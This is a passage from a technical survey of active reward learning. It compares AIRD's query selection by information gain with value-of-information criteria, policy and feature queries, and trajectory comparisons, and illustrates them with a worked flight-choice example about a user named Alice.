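AIRD's choice model hides part of this problem. With β = 0.5, a user comparing two policies that differ only in the first bit would pick the wrong one less than 1% of the time, and her answer would provide 0.94 bits of information. If the policies differed only in the second bit, she would be wrong 38% of the time and her answer would provide 0.04 bits. The better question has the higher information gain here because users in this model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This no longer helps if both differences in reward are large. With rewards of 200 and 20, either answer would provide almost exactly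 one bit, although the first would still be worth ten times as much. The choice model also doesn't help when a difference is large in the training environment but hardly matters where the agent will act.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists measure a question by how much better the agent can expect to do after hearing the answer. Let V(π) be the average true reward of policy π under the agent's current belief, and V(π | answer) the same average after the update. The expected posterior utility (EPU) of a query Q is the reward the agent expects if it asks and then follows the best policy for its new belief. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the improvement over not asking:

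EPU(Q) = Σ_answers P(answer | Q) × max_π V(π | answer)

EVOI(Q) = EPU(Q) − max_π V(π)

A query's value depends on which decision comes next. In the earlier three-flight search, flight A was a $7 nonstop red-eye, B a $6 one-stop red-eye and C an $8 one-stop daytime flight. Under the program's candidate reward functions, a red-eye costs Alice either nothing or $3. If the program's only task is to buy one of those three flights, every query has an EVOI of zero, because A is the best purchase in both cases.

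Now suppose the program will next have to choose between a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop. It will buy the red-eye unless its belief in the $3 penalty rises above two thirds. Knowing the penalty for certain would be worth 50 cents on average. With β = 0.5, the queries from the three-flight search have these values:

| Query | Information gain, asked once | EVOI, asked once | EVOI, asked twice |
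|---|---|---|---|
| {B, C} | 0.093 bits | 4.2 cents | 12.1 cents |
| {A, C} | 0.034 bits | 4.4 cents | 7.3 cents |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a single question, {A, C} is slightly better than {B, C}, although it gives about a third as much information. Alice rarely picks C over A, but when she does, the belief rises to 79%, well past the threshold. She often picks C over B, but that raises the belief to only 70%, just past the threshold. With two questions, {B, C} is clearly better. EVOI is therefore the right measure for the last question before a decision, but an agent that applies it one question at a time can choose a worse first question than it would using information gain.

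### The best shortlist is also the best question

Computing EPU is slow because the agent has to find a new best policy for every possible answer to every possible query. A simpler quantity is the expected utility of selection (EUS), the reward the agent expects if it just follows whichever option the user picks:

EUS(Q) = Σ_{π in Q} P(user picks π) × V(π | user picks π)

This measures how good the list is as a set of recommendations. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves that if the user makes no mistakes, the best recommendation set of a given size is also the best query of that size. Viappiani and Boutilier first published the result in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010).

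The proof starts with any query and lists the policy the agent would follow after each answer. Under the original query, the agent follows one of these policies, but not always the one that suits the user best. If the user picks from the list herself, she gets the best one, so the list's EUS is at least as high as the original query's EPU. A list's EPU is also never lower than its own EUS, because the agent can follow the user's pick. Therefore, no query can have a higher EPU than the list with the highest EUS.

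The reverse does not hold, as an example with four laptops shows. Half the users care only about speed and half only about battery life. Two laptops are extreme, scoring 1 on one quality and 0.05 on the other, and two are moderate, scoring 0.6 on one and 0.5 on the other. Each kind includes one laptop that is better on speed and one that is better on battery life. The moderate laptops have the highest average utility, 0.55, but offering both gives an EUS of only 0.6, while offering both extreme ones gives an EUS of 1. All pairs are equally good as queries, because the user's choice from any pair reveals which quality they care about, and the program can then recommend a laptop outside that pair.

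If users make mistakes but every wrong option has the same small probability, the best recommendation set of at most k options is still the best query of at most k. The result is weaker under the choice model that AIRD uses, where Viappiani and Boutilier prove only that the value of the best recommendation set is within a fixed limit of the best query's. That limit is 0.279/β for two options and about 0.72/β for five. For Alice, the two-option limit at β = 0.5 is 56 cents, but perfect knowledge would be worth only 50 cents, so the theorem gives no useful assurance there. It is more useful in AIRD's flight task, where two random flights differ by about 26. The actual difference can also be much smaller than the limit. In an example with five items and very noisy answers, the best recommendation set and the best query were different pairs, but their values differed by 0.015 when the limit was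 0.279.

Engineers now use the same idea to tune designs by asking people which of two results they prefer. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) chooses the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. In *qEUBO* (2023), Astudillo, Lin and colleagues extend this criterion to larger sets and prove that it gives the best single question when answers contain no mistakes. According to *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), the criterion is commonly used and is included in BoTorch, a standard software library.

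### Choices among decisions are enough for one question

A program could ask Alice many other kinds of question, such as whether avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) prove in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* that no single question with k possible answers can be worth more than the best question that asks the user to choose among k decisions. If Alice said yes to the red-eye question, the program would buy the daytime flight, and if she said no, the red-eye. It can instead ask which of those two flights she prefers. Whatever her true reward is, her pick is at least as good for her as the flight it would have bought after the original question. The argument works for any question, but it requires her to pick correctly.

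The result fails for a series of questions. Suppose there are four decisions, any ranking of them is possible, and the agent can ask two questions with two answers each. If each question compares two decisions, each answer rules out one of them, so at least two candidates remain after both questions. The agent can always find the best decision by asking first whether it is in the first pair or the second, and then which member of that pair is better.

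Cohn and colleagues call these decision-set queries and prove that they are sufficient for a series of any length. An agent can plan n questions with k answers each by finding the best single choice among kⁿ decisions and then dividing those decisions into nested groups. For 20 questions with five answers each, kⁿ is about 95 trillion. People would also struggle to compare groups of decisions unless the groups matched familiar categories. "Would your favourite flight be a nonstop or a one-stop?" is easy to answer, but most ways of dividing a robot's policies don't match such categories.

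### Building a query from policies

A robot usually has far too many policies to list, so it cannot simply score each one. Zhang and colleagues solve this for a finite set of reward hypotheses and a user who makes no mistakes. Without mistakes, EUS is just the average, over the hypotheses, of the reward earned by the best policy on the list. Their method builds the list greedily. It starts with the best policy for the mean reward, then repeatedly adds the policy π with the largest value of

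Σ_r P(r) × max(V_r(π) − best_r, 0)

Here V_r(π) is the reward that π earns under hypothesis r, and best_r is the highest reward that any policy already on the list earns under r. A new policy gets credit under each hypothesis where it beats every policy on the list, and it is not penalized under the others because the user would pick another option in those cases.

The robot finds this policy with a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The continuous variables are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The reward under any hypothesis is a weighted sum of these counts, and linear constraints limit the counts to behaviour that is possible in the environment. Each hypothesis also has a yes-or-no variable that determines whether the new policy's advantage under that hypothesis is included.

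Once the program has set the yes-or-no variables, it only has to do ordinary planning for the average of the hypotheses marked "yes". Every policy in the best recommendation set is therefore optimal for the mean reward of some subset of the hypotheses. In the two-bit example, if the list starts with a policy that guesses 0 for both bits, the next subset consists of the two hypotheses in which the first bit is 1. The resulting policy raises the EUS from 5.5 to 10.5, the best possible result for two options. The problem is hard because there are so many subsets. Ten hypotheses have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and 20 have more than a million. Good solvers avoid checking them all, but in the worst case the work grows at this rate.

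### What the bound guarantees

The greedy list's EUS is at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best possible. That is 75% for two options, 67% for five, and never less than 63%. The guarantee requires rewards that are not negative, and it applies to the whole expected reward, not to the improvement that asking brings. Cohn and colleagues describe it as a guarantee on EVOI, but a small example shows that this is wrong. Four hypotheses are equally likely, and the robot can follow any of four policies:

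| Policy | Reward under H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Early | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Odd | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 | 0 | 5.1 |

The greedy method starts with Safe. Adding Odd raises the EUS to 7.7, while adding Early or Late raises it only to 7.6, so the robot asks about Safe and Odd. Asking about Early and Late would have given 10. The greedy query achieves 77% of the best expected reward, which satisfies the bound. But the robot could expect 5.2 without asking, so the query improves its expected reward by 2.5 out of a possible 4.8, or 52%. If an agent already does fairly well without asking, a query that adds no expected reward can satisfy the bound.

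### From policies to short trajectories

A policy specifies an action for every state, which is too much for most people to judge, so researchers usually show short trajectories that begin in the same state. Zhang and colleagues first construct the policy query the robot would ideally ask, then look for the trajectory query whose answer best predicts the user's answer to the ideal query. They call this query projection. It minimises the entropy that would remain in the ideal query's answer after the user had answered the trajectory query. This is still a form of information gain, but it concerns only the distinction that matters for the plan.

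For each possible starting state, the robot takes each policy in the ideal query and finds the hypotheses under which that policy beats the others. It draws one of those hypotheses, computes the best policy for it, and shows the user the first few steps of that policy as one option. The robot does not show the ideal query's own policies because they are optimal for averages of hypotheses and may not resemble what any user would want. The method assumes that the user picks the trajectory closest to what she would do herself, not the one with the highest reward, because a good route to a distant reward may collect nothing in its first few steps.

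The main test was a rock-collecting task on a 5 × 30 grid, in which the robot takes four steps, each north, northeast or northwest. There were 5 or 10 equally likely hypotheses, each of which gave a positive reward for its own group of rocks and −1 for every other rock. The positive reward was 1 under every hypothesis in one setting, and 2 under half of them in another. In a third, it was 5 under a single hypothesis and 1 under the rest. Each result is an average of 40 trials with randomly placed rocks.

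With two options per query, projection had a higher EVOI than two earlier methods, one that maximizes the expected change in the belief and one that maximizes the difference between trajectories. Its lead was larger when the hypotheses had unequal rewards, which fits the two-bit example. With ten hypotheses, a question that separates the one worth 5 from the rest gives only 0.47 bits, while a question that divides them evenly gives 1 bit, but the robot needs the less informative question. The lead shrank as the number of options grew, because a long list reveals most of the relevant distinctions however the robot chooses it. Projection was also slower than the earlier methods, by a few seconds in some cases.

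Zhang and colleagues also compared the integer program with sampling random queries made of subset-optimal policies and keeping the best. With ten hypotheses and two options, the greedy query always beat the best of 10 samples. It also beat the best of 50 when a single hypothesis had the high reward, because random subsets seldom produce a policy that collects the few rocks with that reward.

A driving test had five hypotheses about the user: a driver who avoids other cars, one who prefers to hit them, one who changes lanes just before a collision, and two who avoid cars but prefer the leftmost or rightmost lane. The most valuable question was whether the user wants to hit other cars. Projection found this question and did as well as the ideal policy query. The method that maximises differences compared the leftmost and rightmost trajectories, which differ most but are both harmless. The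 method based on belief change did worse when queries had two options but caught up when they had more.

### When the agent can ask many questions

Zhang and colleagues report that projection still worked best when the robot could ask a few questions in a row, but that other methods could overtake it as the number grew. Once the robot can ask roughly log₂ n two-option questions, where n is the number of hypotheses, a good strategy is to eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses each time. That takes three or four questions for ten hypotheses and 20 for a million. The robot then knows the true reward, so it no longer matters which distinctions were important. The belief-change method roughly followed this strategy, and when the number of questions approached the number of hypotheses, every method except random selection found the right hypothesis.

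An agent that can ask an intermediate number of questions can aim to learn only enough to choose well. Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015) note in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* that choosing each question by its immediate EVOI can do arbitrarily badly over a series of questions. Their method, DiRECt, groups hypotheses by which decisions would be nearly optimal under them, and stops when one decision is nearly optimal under every remaining hypothesis. It builds on Golovin and colleagues' criterion of separating pairs of rival hypotheses, and counts two hypotheses as rivals only if they call for different decisions.

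DiRECt's expected number of questions is at most 2r ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis and r reflects how much the groups overlap. For a million equally likely hypotheses and no overlap (r = 1), the factor is about 29, so the bound rules out extremely poor performance but doesn't predict typical performance. In a simulated film recommender that asked people to compare pairs of films, DiRECt needed fewer questions than one-step EVOI and every other method except one, which took far longer to run. When a robot had to locate a button by touch, one-step EVOI did about as well as DiRECt, probably because a few touches were enough.

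### Policy queries and AIRD

The two approaches suit different situations:

| | Policy queries with projection | AIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hypotheses in the main tests | 5 or 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Questions | 1 | 20 |
| User's mistakes | None | Modelled, with β = 0.5 |
| Planning | New integer programs for each query | 100 plans, computed once |
| Where the agent acts | The environment it asks about | 100 unseen environments |

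Twenty queries with five options each can supply more than enough information to identify one of a million hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore implies that AIRD asks enough queries for reducing uncertainty in general to work well, at least if the user seldom errs. By contrast, if an agent can ask only two or three questions, choosing them by information gain could waste most of them.

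Using the integer program in AIRD would be impractical. It would need a yes-or-no variable for each of the million hypotheses. Each answer also changes the hypotheses' probabilities, so the user would have to wait for a new solution before every question. A small sample of hypotheses would make the program manageable but could omit an unlikely hypothesis with a lot at stake. The program also assumes that the user answers perfectly, so a single mistake would permanently eliminate the true reward.

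AIRD could use the value criterion without the integer program. Mindermann and colleagues measure regret in the test environments but do not use it to select queries. To select queries this way, an agent would need examples of the environments it expects to act in. With 100 such environments and 100 stored plans for each, it would compute 10,000 plans in advance. For linear rewards and 5,000 sampled hypotheses, computing the EVOI of a five-option query would then take about 1.5 million multiply-adds. A greedy search over 400 lists would take about 600 million, which is a matter of seconds. This estimate assumes the stored plans include a good one for each possible belief. The agent would also still plan only one question ahead, so the criterion would be most useful near the end of a session.

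### Recent decision-aware methods

Ellis and colleagues offer a compromise for an agent that does not know exactly which decisions it will face. The designer supplies a measure of how alike two reward functions are in practice, for example whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. The agent then picks the question whose answer should leave two reward functions drawn from its updated belief most alike on average. With the ranking measure, differences in the weights that never change the ranking do not affect which question it picks. The trajectories can come from the environment where the agent will act, even if the user answers questions about a different one. The calculation requires no planning.

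They tested this with simulated users on artificial data, on a robot arm that feeds a patient, and on online comments. In each case the agent learned in one setting and was judged in another. For example, it moved to a different model of arm, or from a forum about pets' health to one about philosophy. The method beat information gain by up to 85% on measures of how well the learned reward matched the true one. These measures concern the reward function, so the tests do not show how much better the resulting decisions would be. The setup is still the closest to AIRD's.

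Ellis and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues, which picks two probable reward functions where the best plan for one would perform poorly if the other were true. It then asks the user to compare each function's best plan. The main objection to this method is that it needs the best plan for any reward function it considers. AIRD already has these plans for its proxy pool, so it could check every pair.

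Some papers apply the same principle to other kinds of feedback. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and selects the pairs for what they reveal about a treatment's effect rather than about the clinicians' preferences as a whole. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) requests reward labels for states that have uncertain rewards and lie on a reachable path to valuable states. General uncertainty is still a common substitute. For example, *QUIVER* (2026), which decides when to consult a user during a search for good designs, scores its preference questions by the expected reduction in entropy.

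Because EVOI is measured in the same units as the reward, it also suits Boutilier's rule of asking a question only when its benefit exceeds its cost. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents that help people with tasks such as choosing a product. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant similarly weighs clarifying questions against the value of answering immediately.

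With this rule, nobody has to decide how many bits Alice's time is worth, but the program can stop asking too early. Suppose each question costs her 5 cents' worth of time. The best single question is worth 4.4 cents, so the program would ask nothing. If it instead asked {B, C}, and asked again only if she chose C, the answers would on average be worth 12.1 cents and cost 7.2 cents.

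## Asking about feature weights or trajectories

In the queries so far, Alice chooses from complete reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues also designed the feature query, in which she sets part of the reward function herself. The agent fixes most of the weights and leaves one, two or three free, and she adjusts those until the resulting behaviour is as good as she can make it. The researchers suggest a screen with a slider for each free weight, so that she can watch the behaviour change as she moves it.

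A slider changes only one weight, which is meant to spare Alice from comparing behaviours that differ in many ways at once. The agent still has to set the other weights, because without them it would have no behaviour to show her. Alice can then judge the trajectories she sees without worrying about whether her setting would work everywhere.

### What a slider can reveal

In the search with three flights, A is a $7 nonstop red-eye, B a $6 one-stop red-eye and C an $8 one-stop daytime flight. The ticket program is trying to determine whether Alice doesn't mind red-eyes or would pay up to $3 more to avoid one. It lets her set the weight on red-eyes with a slider that has nine evenly spaced settings from −9 to 9. How much it can learn from her answer depends on the weights it fixes for price and stops. With β = 0.5 and both hypotheses equally likely, three choices of these fixed weights compare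 as follows.

| Fixed weights (price, stops) | What the program buys across the nine settings | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | C at four settings, B at five | 0.090 bits |
| 0, 0 | C at four, A or B at random at four, any flight at random at one | 0.060 bits |
| −1, −5 | C at two, A at seven | 0.011 bits |

The last row uses Alice's true weights for price and stops, and it makes the worst question because it brings back flight A, which she prefers under either hypothesis. The best slider ignores stops, so she has to choose between B and C.

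The program learns only from the behaviour that a setting produces. In the first row, settings of −9 and −2.25 both result in buying flight C, so both lead to the same belief. Mindermann and colleagues mention the advantage that Alice could set a familiar weight directly, without looking at any behaviour. But if she entered exactly −3 because she knows how much she minds a red-eye, their update would use only the resulting purchase, not the number.

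### Choosing the free and fixed weights

Computing the expected information gain requires a finite list of possible answers, so the agent considers nine values if one weight is free, five values for each weight if two are free, and three for each if three are free. That makes 9, 25 or 27 reward functions per query, and an answer can carry at most 3.2, 4.6 or 4.8 bits, compared with 2.3 for a discrete query with five options. Adding a third free weight hardly raises the limit because the steps become coarser. Mindermann and colleagues found little benefit in using finer steps for the agent's calculation, and the user can still set each weight on a slider with as many steps as she likes.

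The agent chooses the free features greedily, one at a time, the same way it chooses the options in a discrete query. For each feature it tries, it also uses gradient descent to look for the best fixed weights, changing them in small steps in whichever direction improves the gain fastest.

Gradient descent can't improve the weights with an ordinary planner, because a small change in them usually has no effect on the gain. For example, if the program changed its fixed weight on stops from −5 to −4.9, it would still buy the same flights. Mindermann and colleagues therefore use soft value iteration. Value iteration works out how good each state is by repeatedly looking one step ahead to the best action. The soft version chooses better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one, so even a small change in the weights slightly changes the behaviour. The search still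 got stuck on settings that were better than their neighbours but not the best overall. Starting from the best of a few random settings improved the results considerably, and random search alone worked reasonably well.

All this planning takes place while the user waits. The paper's settings are 20 random searches and 20 gradient steps. If the agent repeats both for each of 20 candidate features, a question with one free weight requires about 7,200 plans. By comparison, 100 stored plans are enough for a whole session of discrete queries. In the small test worlds used in 2018, even the most computationally demanding settings took only a few seconds per query on one graphics processor. If each plan took a minute, one question would take five days. The later project *risk averse batch active inverse reward design* left out feature queries because of performance issues.

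Mindermann and colleagues tested three versions with one free weight. The first freed a random feature and set all the other weights to zero. The second chose the free feature actively but kept the other weights at zero, and the third optimised both the free feature and the fixed weights. The third did best, but the second also gave good results and needed much less computation. With every fixed weight at zero, 20 features with nine settings each need just 180 plans, which an agent could store because they don't depend on its belief.

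### Nonlinear true rewards

Suppose Alice doesn't mind a nonstop red-eye, but a red-eye with a stop costs her $3 because she has to spend part of the night in an airport. No linear reward can express this, since the penalty depends on two features together. A program that considers only linear rewards asks her to choose between B and C. She favours C slightly, exactly as she would if every red-eye cost her $3. After 20 such answers, the program would typically be 99.6% sure that every red-eye costs her $3, with about 0.04 bits of entropy left. It would then buy an $8 nonstop daytime flight instead of a $6 nonstop red-eye, and Alice would lose $2.

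This explains the low entropy and high regret in the AIRD test where the agent wrongly assumed a linear reward. The agent had settled on one of its hypotheses, but they were all wrong.

Adding the right hypotheses solves the problem, even if every reward function that Alice sees is linear. The program can ask her to choose between A and C, and simple linear proxies are enough to produce both purchases. She picks C 18% of the time if every red-eye costs $3, but 5% of the time if the penalty applies only to red-eyes with a stop. Her answer therefore helps separate the two explanations.

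When the agent considered quadratic rewards, actively chosen linear feature queries with one free weight did better than both random feature queries and repeated IRD. Mindermann and colleagues conclude that linear queries are enough to infer a reward with hundreds of interaction terms. But the agent only had to pick the true reward from a finite list, as in the tests of discrete queries. A newly drawn quadratic reward has 230 weights, and its correlation with the closest of a million random hypotheses would be only about 0.3.

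Planning with the mean of the belief still works here, because every hypothesis is a weighted sum of the same 230 terms. Neural networks with different internal features have no such mean. Mindermann and colleagues suggest having the networks share every layer except the last, or having the agent act on the single most probable reward function.

### How active trajectory comparison works

An agent can also show the user two trajectories and ask which she prefers, without using reward functions to produce them. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, describe a method of this kind for robots with linear rewards:

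1. The robot creates 500,000 pairs of trajectories by taking random actions from a fixed starting state.
2. It draws 1,000 lists of weights from its current belief. It keeps the lists within a fixed length, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory is better.
3. It computes the expected information gain of every pair.
4. It takes the 200 pairs with the highest gain and selects ten that are informative but also different from one another.
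5. The user answers all ten questions. The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule and goes back to step 2.

The gain in step 3 is the same quantity AIRD uses. When the questions end, the robot uses the mean of its belief as the learned reward.

The robot asks ten questions at a time to save the user from waiting. An older approach searched the continuous space of robot actions for the best pair before each question. In four simulated tasks, this took between 36 and 146 seconds per question, and for a robot arm it could not produce questions in a reasonable time. The new method took three to four seconds per question, partly because it had generated its trajectories beforehand. However, the robot cannot use an answer to choose other questions in the same batch.

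Biyik, Anari and Sadigh also ran a study with ten people, using a simpler way to pick the batches. Each person answered 150 questions per task. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in a simulator, and about 100 for throwing an object towards the person's preferred basket.

### Trajectory comparison in 2026

Much recent work replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which doesn't need hand-designed features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, from September 2026, keeps a bell-shaped belief over 200 directions in which the network's parameters can vary. It finds these directions by training a network briefly on eight answered comparisons and recording how the parameters change. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief using only that answer, while the other methods in the study retrain on all the answers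 so far. The agent then draws 100 networks from the belief and picks the comparison with the highest information gain from a pool of 150,000.

The main tests used 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and movement through mazes. A simulated user answered 60 questions about 50-step segments and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. The tests measured how well the learned reward predicted the answers to 3,000 other comparisons. The new method clearly beat three of four other ways of representing uncertainty. It matched the fourth, which samples many versions of the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes per run instead of 13 hours.

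Choosing the questions actively contributed little to this result. The active version scored 0.01 higher than the same method with random questions, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Active selection did help a more common method that trains five separate networks, raising its score by 0.12. When the answers came from real people, active selection helped none of the five methods, and none predicted the answers well. The paper suggests that the answers mixed the preferences of many people. The methods differed less in the robot behaviour they produced than in their predictions. Policies trained on the rewards from all the methods performed about equally well, and they matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

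Active selection had a much clearer advantage in the AIRD experiments, where the agent had an exact belief and the right model of the user's mistakes. It helps less when the belief is approximate or the answers come from people who disagree.

Other methods change where the trajectories come from. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) teaches a controller using pairs of trajectories, either picked from a fixed collection for their uncertainty and variety or newly generated with the controller learned so far. In *UBP2* (2026), the agent accounts for its limited number of questions as it explores, so that its own experience contains informative segments.

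Merker and colleagues instead change the model of how the user answers. Each question has a separate rationality parameter for every feature, which controls how much that feature influences the predicted answer. The robot directs the user's attention to certain features and sets the parameters to match. Each question then concerns only a few features, as a feature query does, but the user just picks one of two trajectories. If she pays attention to something else, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from her choice.

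### Reward functions or trajectories?

Alice judges reward functions by the behaviour they produce, but Mindermann and colleagues still argue for comparing reward functions. Their main reason is that reward functions form a smaller and more structured space to search. In Chilly World, a linear reward has 20 weights, while 20 steps with four possible moves allow about 1.1 trillion sequences of actions. Engineers have often built useful knowledge into the features, such as an object's estimated position, and a search over rewards uses it. Every behaviour in a discrete query is also optimal for some reward function, so it should make more sense to a person than random movement.

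The argument about features is weaker than it sounds, because trajectory methods such as the one with batches of ten also learn weights for designed features. They ignore the features only when generating trajectories. An agent can also ask about poor behaviour without reward functions, although Mindermann and colleagues see such questions as AIRD's advantage over many trajectory methods. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh point out that comparisons between suboptimal trajectories can reveal the true reward if they cover the range of features well.

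If each reward function leads to a single trajectory, a discrete query is equivalent to a trajectory comparison with the same options, because Alice sees the same behaviours and the formula for her choice is identical. The approaches differ only in how the agent finds the options. If it starts from reward functions, it must compute a plan for each option, though it can do this in advance. It also needs features for the proxies, and it can't offer behaviours that aren't optimal for any proxy, such as a route that is middling in every respect. Random or recorded trajectories avoid these restrictions, but many may be useless or confusing.

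Many trajectory methods start from reward functions. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes two selection rules that first choose a pair of weight lists and then find the best trajectory for each. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) does the same to avoid showing people unrealistic driving. Tung and colleagues also plan trajectories for reward functions drawn from the current belief, so their questions are effectively discrete queries with two options.

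An agent can also produce realistic trajectories without planning for a reward. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) search for trajectories directly, but penalise those that are improbable under a model trained on recorded behaviour. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Because the trajectories are hypothetical, the method can show the user rare and dangerous situations without causing them.

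Mindermann and colleagues did not test whether designed reward features lead to more efficient queries than trajectory methods. They left this for future work, and no study published since appears to have compared AIRD's discrete queries with active trajectory comparison.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) compares a regret-based method with an information-gain method. The regret-based method stores the best paths for 200 sampled reward functions, much as AIRD does for its proxy pool. The information-gain method chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths. In two driving simulations, giving the information-gain method the best paths for sampled reward functions made no difference to its results. But in a navigation task with 19 weights, random paths worked so badly that Wilde et al. gave both methods these best paths. The regret-based method then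 reached the right route in nearly all trials after five questions, while the information-gain method still had an average error of about 15% after eight.

Tung and colleagues also got mixed results in simulation. On their delivery task, random trajectories in randomly varied environments were competitive with planned ones. They attribute this to the random trajectories covering a wider range of features, because they didn't have to reach the customer. In their user study, planned trajectories did better on the same task, and people found them easier to compare. Starting from reward functions thus seems most useful when random behaviour rarely accomplishes the task or when it makes little sense to the person judging it.

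## Unreliable answers, missing features and a true reward outside the set

In most of the 2018 simulations, the agent knew how often the user made mistakes, the training environment contained every feature that mattered, and the true reward was one of the hypotheses. None of this is guaranteed with a real user and a real task.

### When the rationality parameter is wrong

This example reuses the query {B, C}, in which Alice chooses between the $6 one-stop red-eye and the $8 one-stop daytime flight. The ticket program starts out treating a $3 red-eye penalty and no penalty as equally likely. Alice answers with β = 0.5, but the program may assume a different value. Each belief below is the probability the program assigns to the penalty.

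| β the program assumes | Belief after one choice of C | Belief after three choices of C and two of B | Choices of C in a row needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 54.2% | 20 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 69.8% | 76.8% | 4 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 99.9% | 1 |

A program that assumes too low a β learns too little from each answer. When Alice does mind red-eyes, 20 typical answers raise the probability it assigns to that hypothesis to only 69%, compared with 99.6% at the correct β. The program becomes overconfident if β is too high. An Alice who doesn't mind red-eyes still has about a 12% chance of picking C in at least three of five answers, and a program that assumes β = 2 then assigns at least 99.9% probability to the wrong hypothesis.

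A wrong β can also distort how strong a preference seems. Suppose the program has established that Alice minds red-eyes and has to decide whether the penalty is $3 or $5. If it is $5, she picks B by mistake 18% of the time. A program that assumes β = 2 gives such mistakes almost no probability, so a single choice of B cuts the probability it gives $5 from 50% to 2%. A β that is too low misleads the program much more slowly. If the true penalty is $3 and the program assumes β = 0.1, it drifts towards $5, but it needs about 200 typical answers to give $5 a probability of 95%.

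Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated gridworlds, where overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. They also proved that when a person makes a mistake, the probability the agent assigns to that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. They advise guessing low without a good estimate of β.

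A better option is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated users four known reward functions, asked for five responses to each, and chose the β that best explained the responses. Learning with this estimate worked about as well as learning with the true β. They also tested seven people, who compared trajectories and steered an agent with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped when the agent learned from the steering, but made little difference for the comparisons because people answered those almost perfectly. This is encouraging for short discrete queries, although the study was small and used a simple gridworld.

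A single number, β, cannot describe every kind of mistake. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β improved learning from short-sighted users but not from users who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating biased people as if their mistakes were random harmed inference far more than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An agent that assumes her mistakes are random concludes that the two rewards must be nearly equal. AIRD partly avoids this problem by showing finished behaviours, so the user doesn't have to plan. She can still give too much weight to the most noticeable part of a trajectory.

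A nearly correct model of the user is not always good enough. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small, deliberately constructed biases can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model is worthwhile.

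### Questions people can answer

An agent can also reduce mistakes by asking easier questions. Bıyık and colleagues compared choosing questions by information gain with the older rule that favours near-identical options. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, and twelve in a third task with a real robot arm on a mobile base. Participants answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

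The study shows that information gain is better than an older rule with a known flaw, but it did not test random questions. In the accompanying simulations, information gain produced about 3 wrong answers per session, compared with 5 or 6 for the older rule. Random selection produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain.

Letting users say that two options are about equal had a larger effect, roughly halving the number of wrong answers in those simulations. The choice model then needs one more parameter, the smallest difference a person notices. With the value Bıyık and colleagues used, an Alice who minds red-eyes would wrongly choose B over C 18% of the time instead of 38%, and would call the two flights about equal 44% of the time. The expected information gain would rise from 0.093 to 0.108 bits, because she is slightly more likely to answer "about equal" if she minds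 red-eyes. AIRD's discrete queries don't include this answer, but it would be easy to add to queries with two options.

In the 2026 user study by Tung and colleagues, 25 people rated how easy it was to choose between trajectories on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 6 for the planned trajectories and 4.5 for random trajectories in random environments. Participants also reported a lower mental workload with the planned trajectories. But they had been told what to prefer, for example to keep the robot off asphalt roads, which let the researchers score the learned rewards. The study therefore measured how well people applied a stated preference, which may be easier than working out their own.

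### Options the user never considered

A user can answer sensibly and still mislead an agent that is wrong about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

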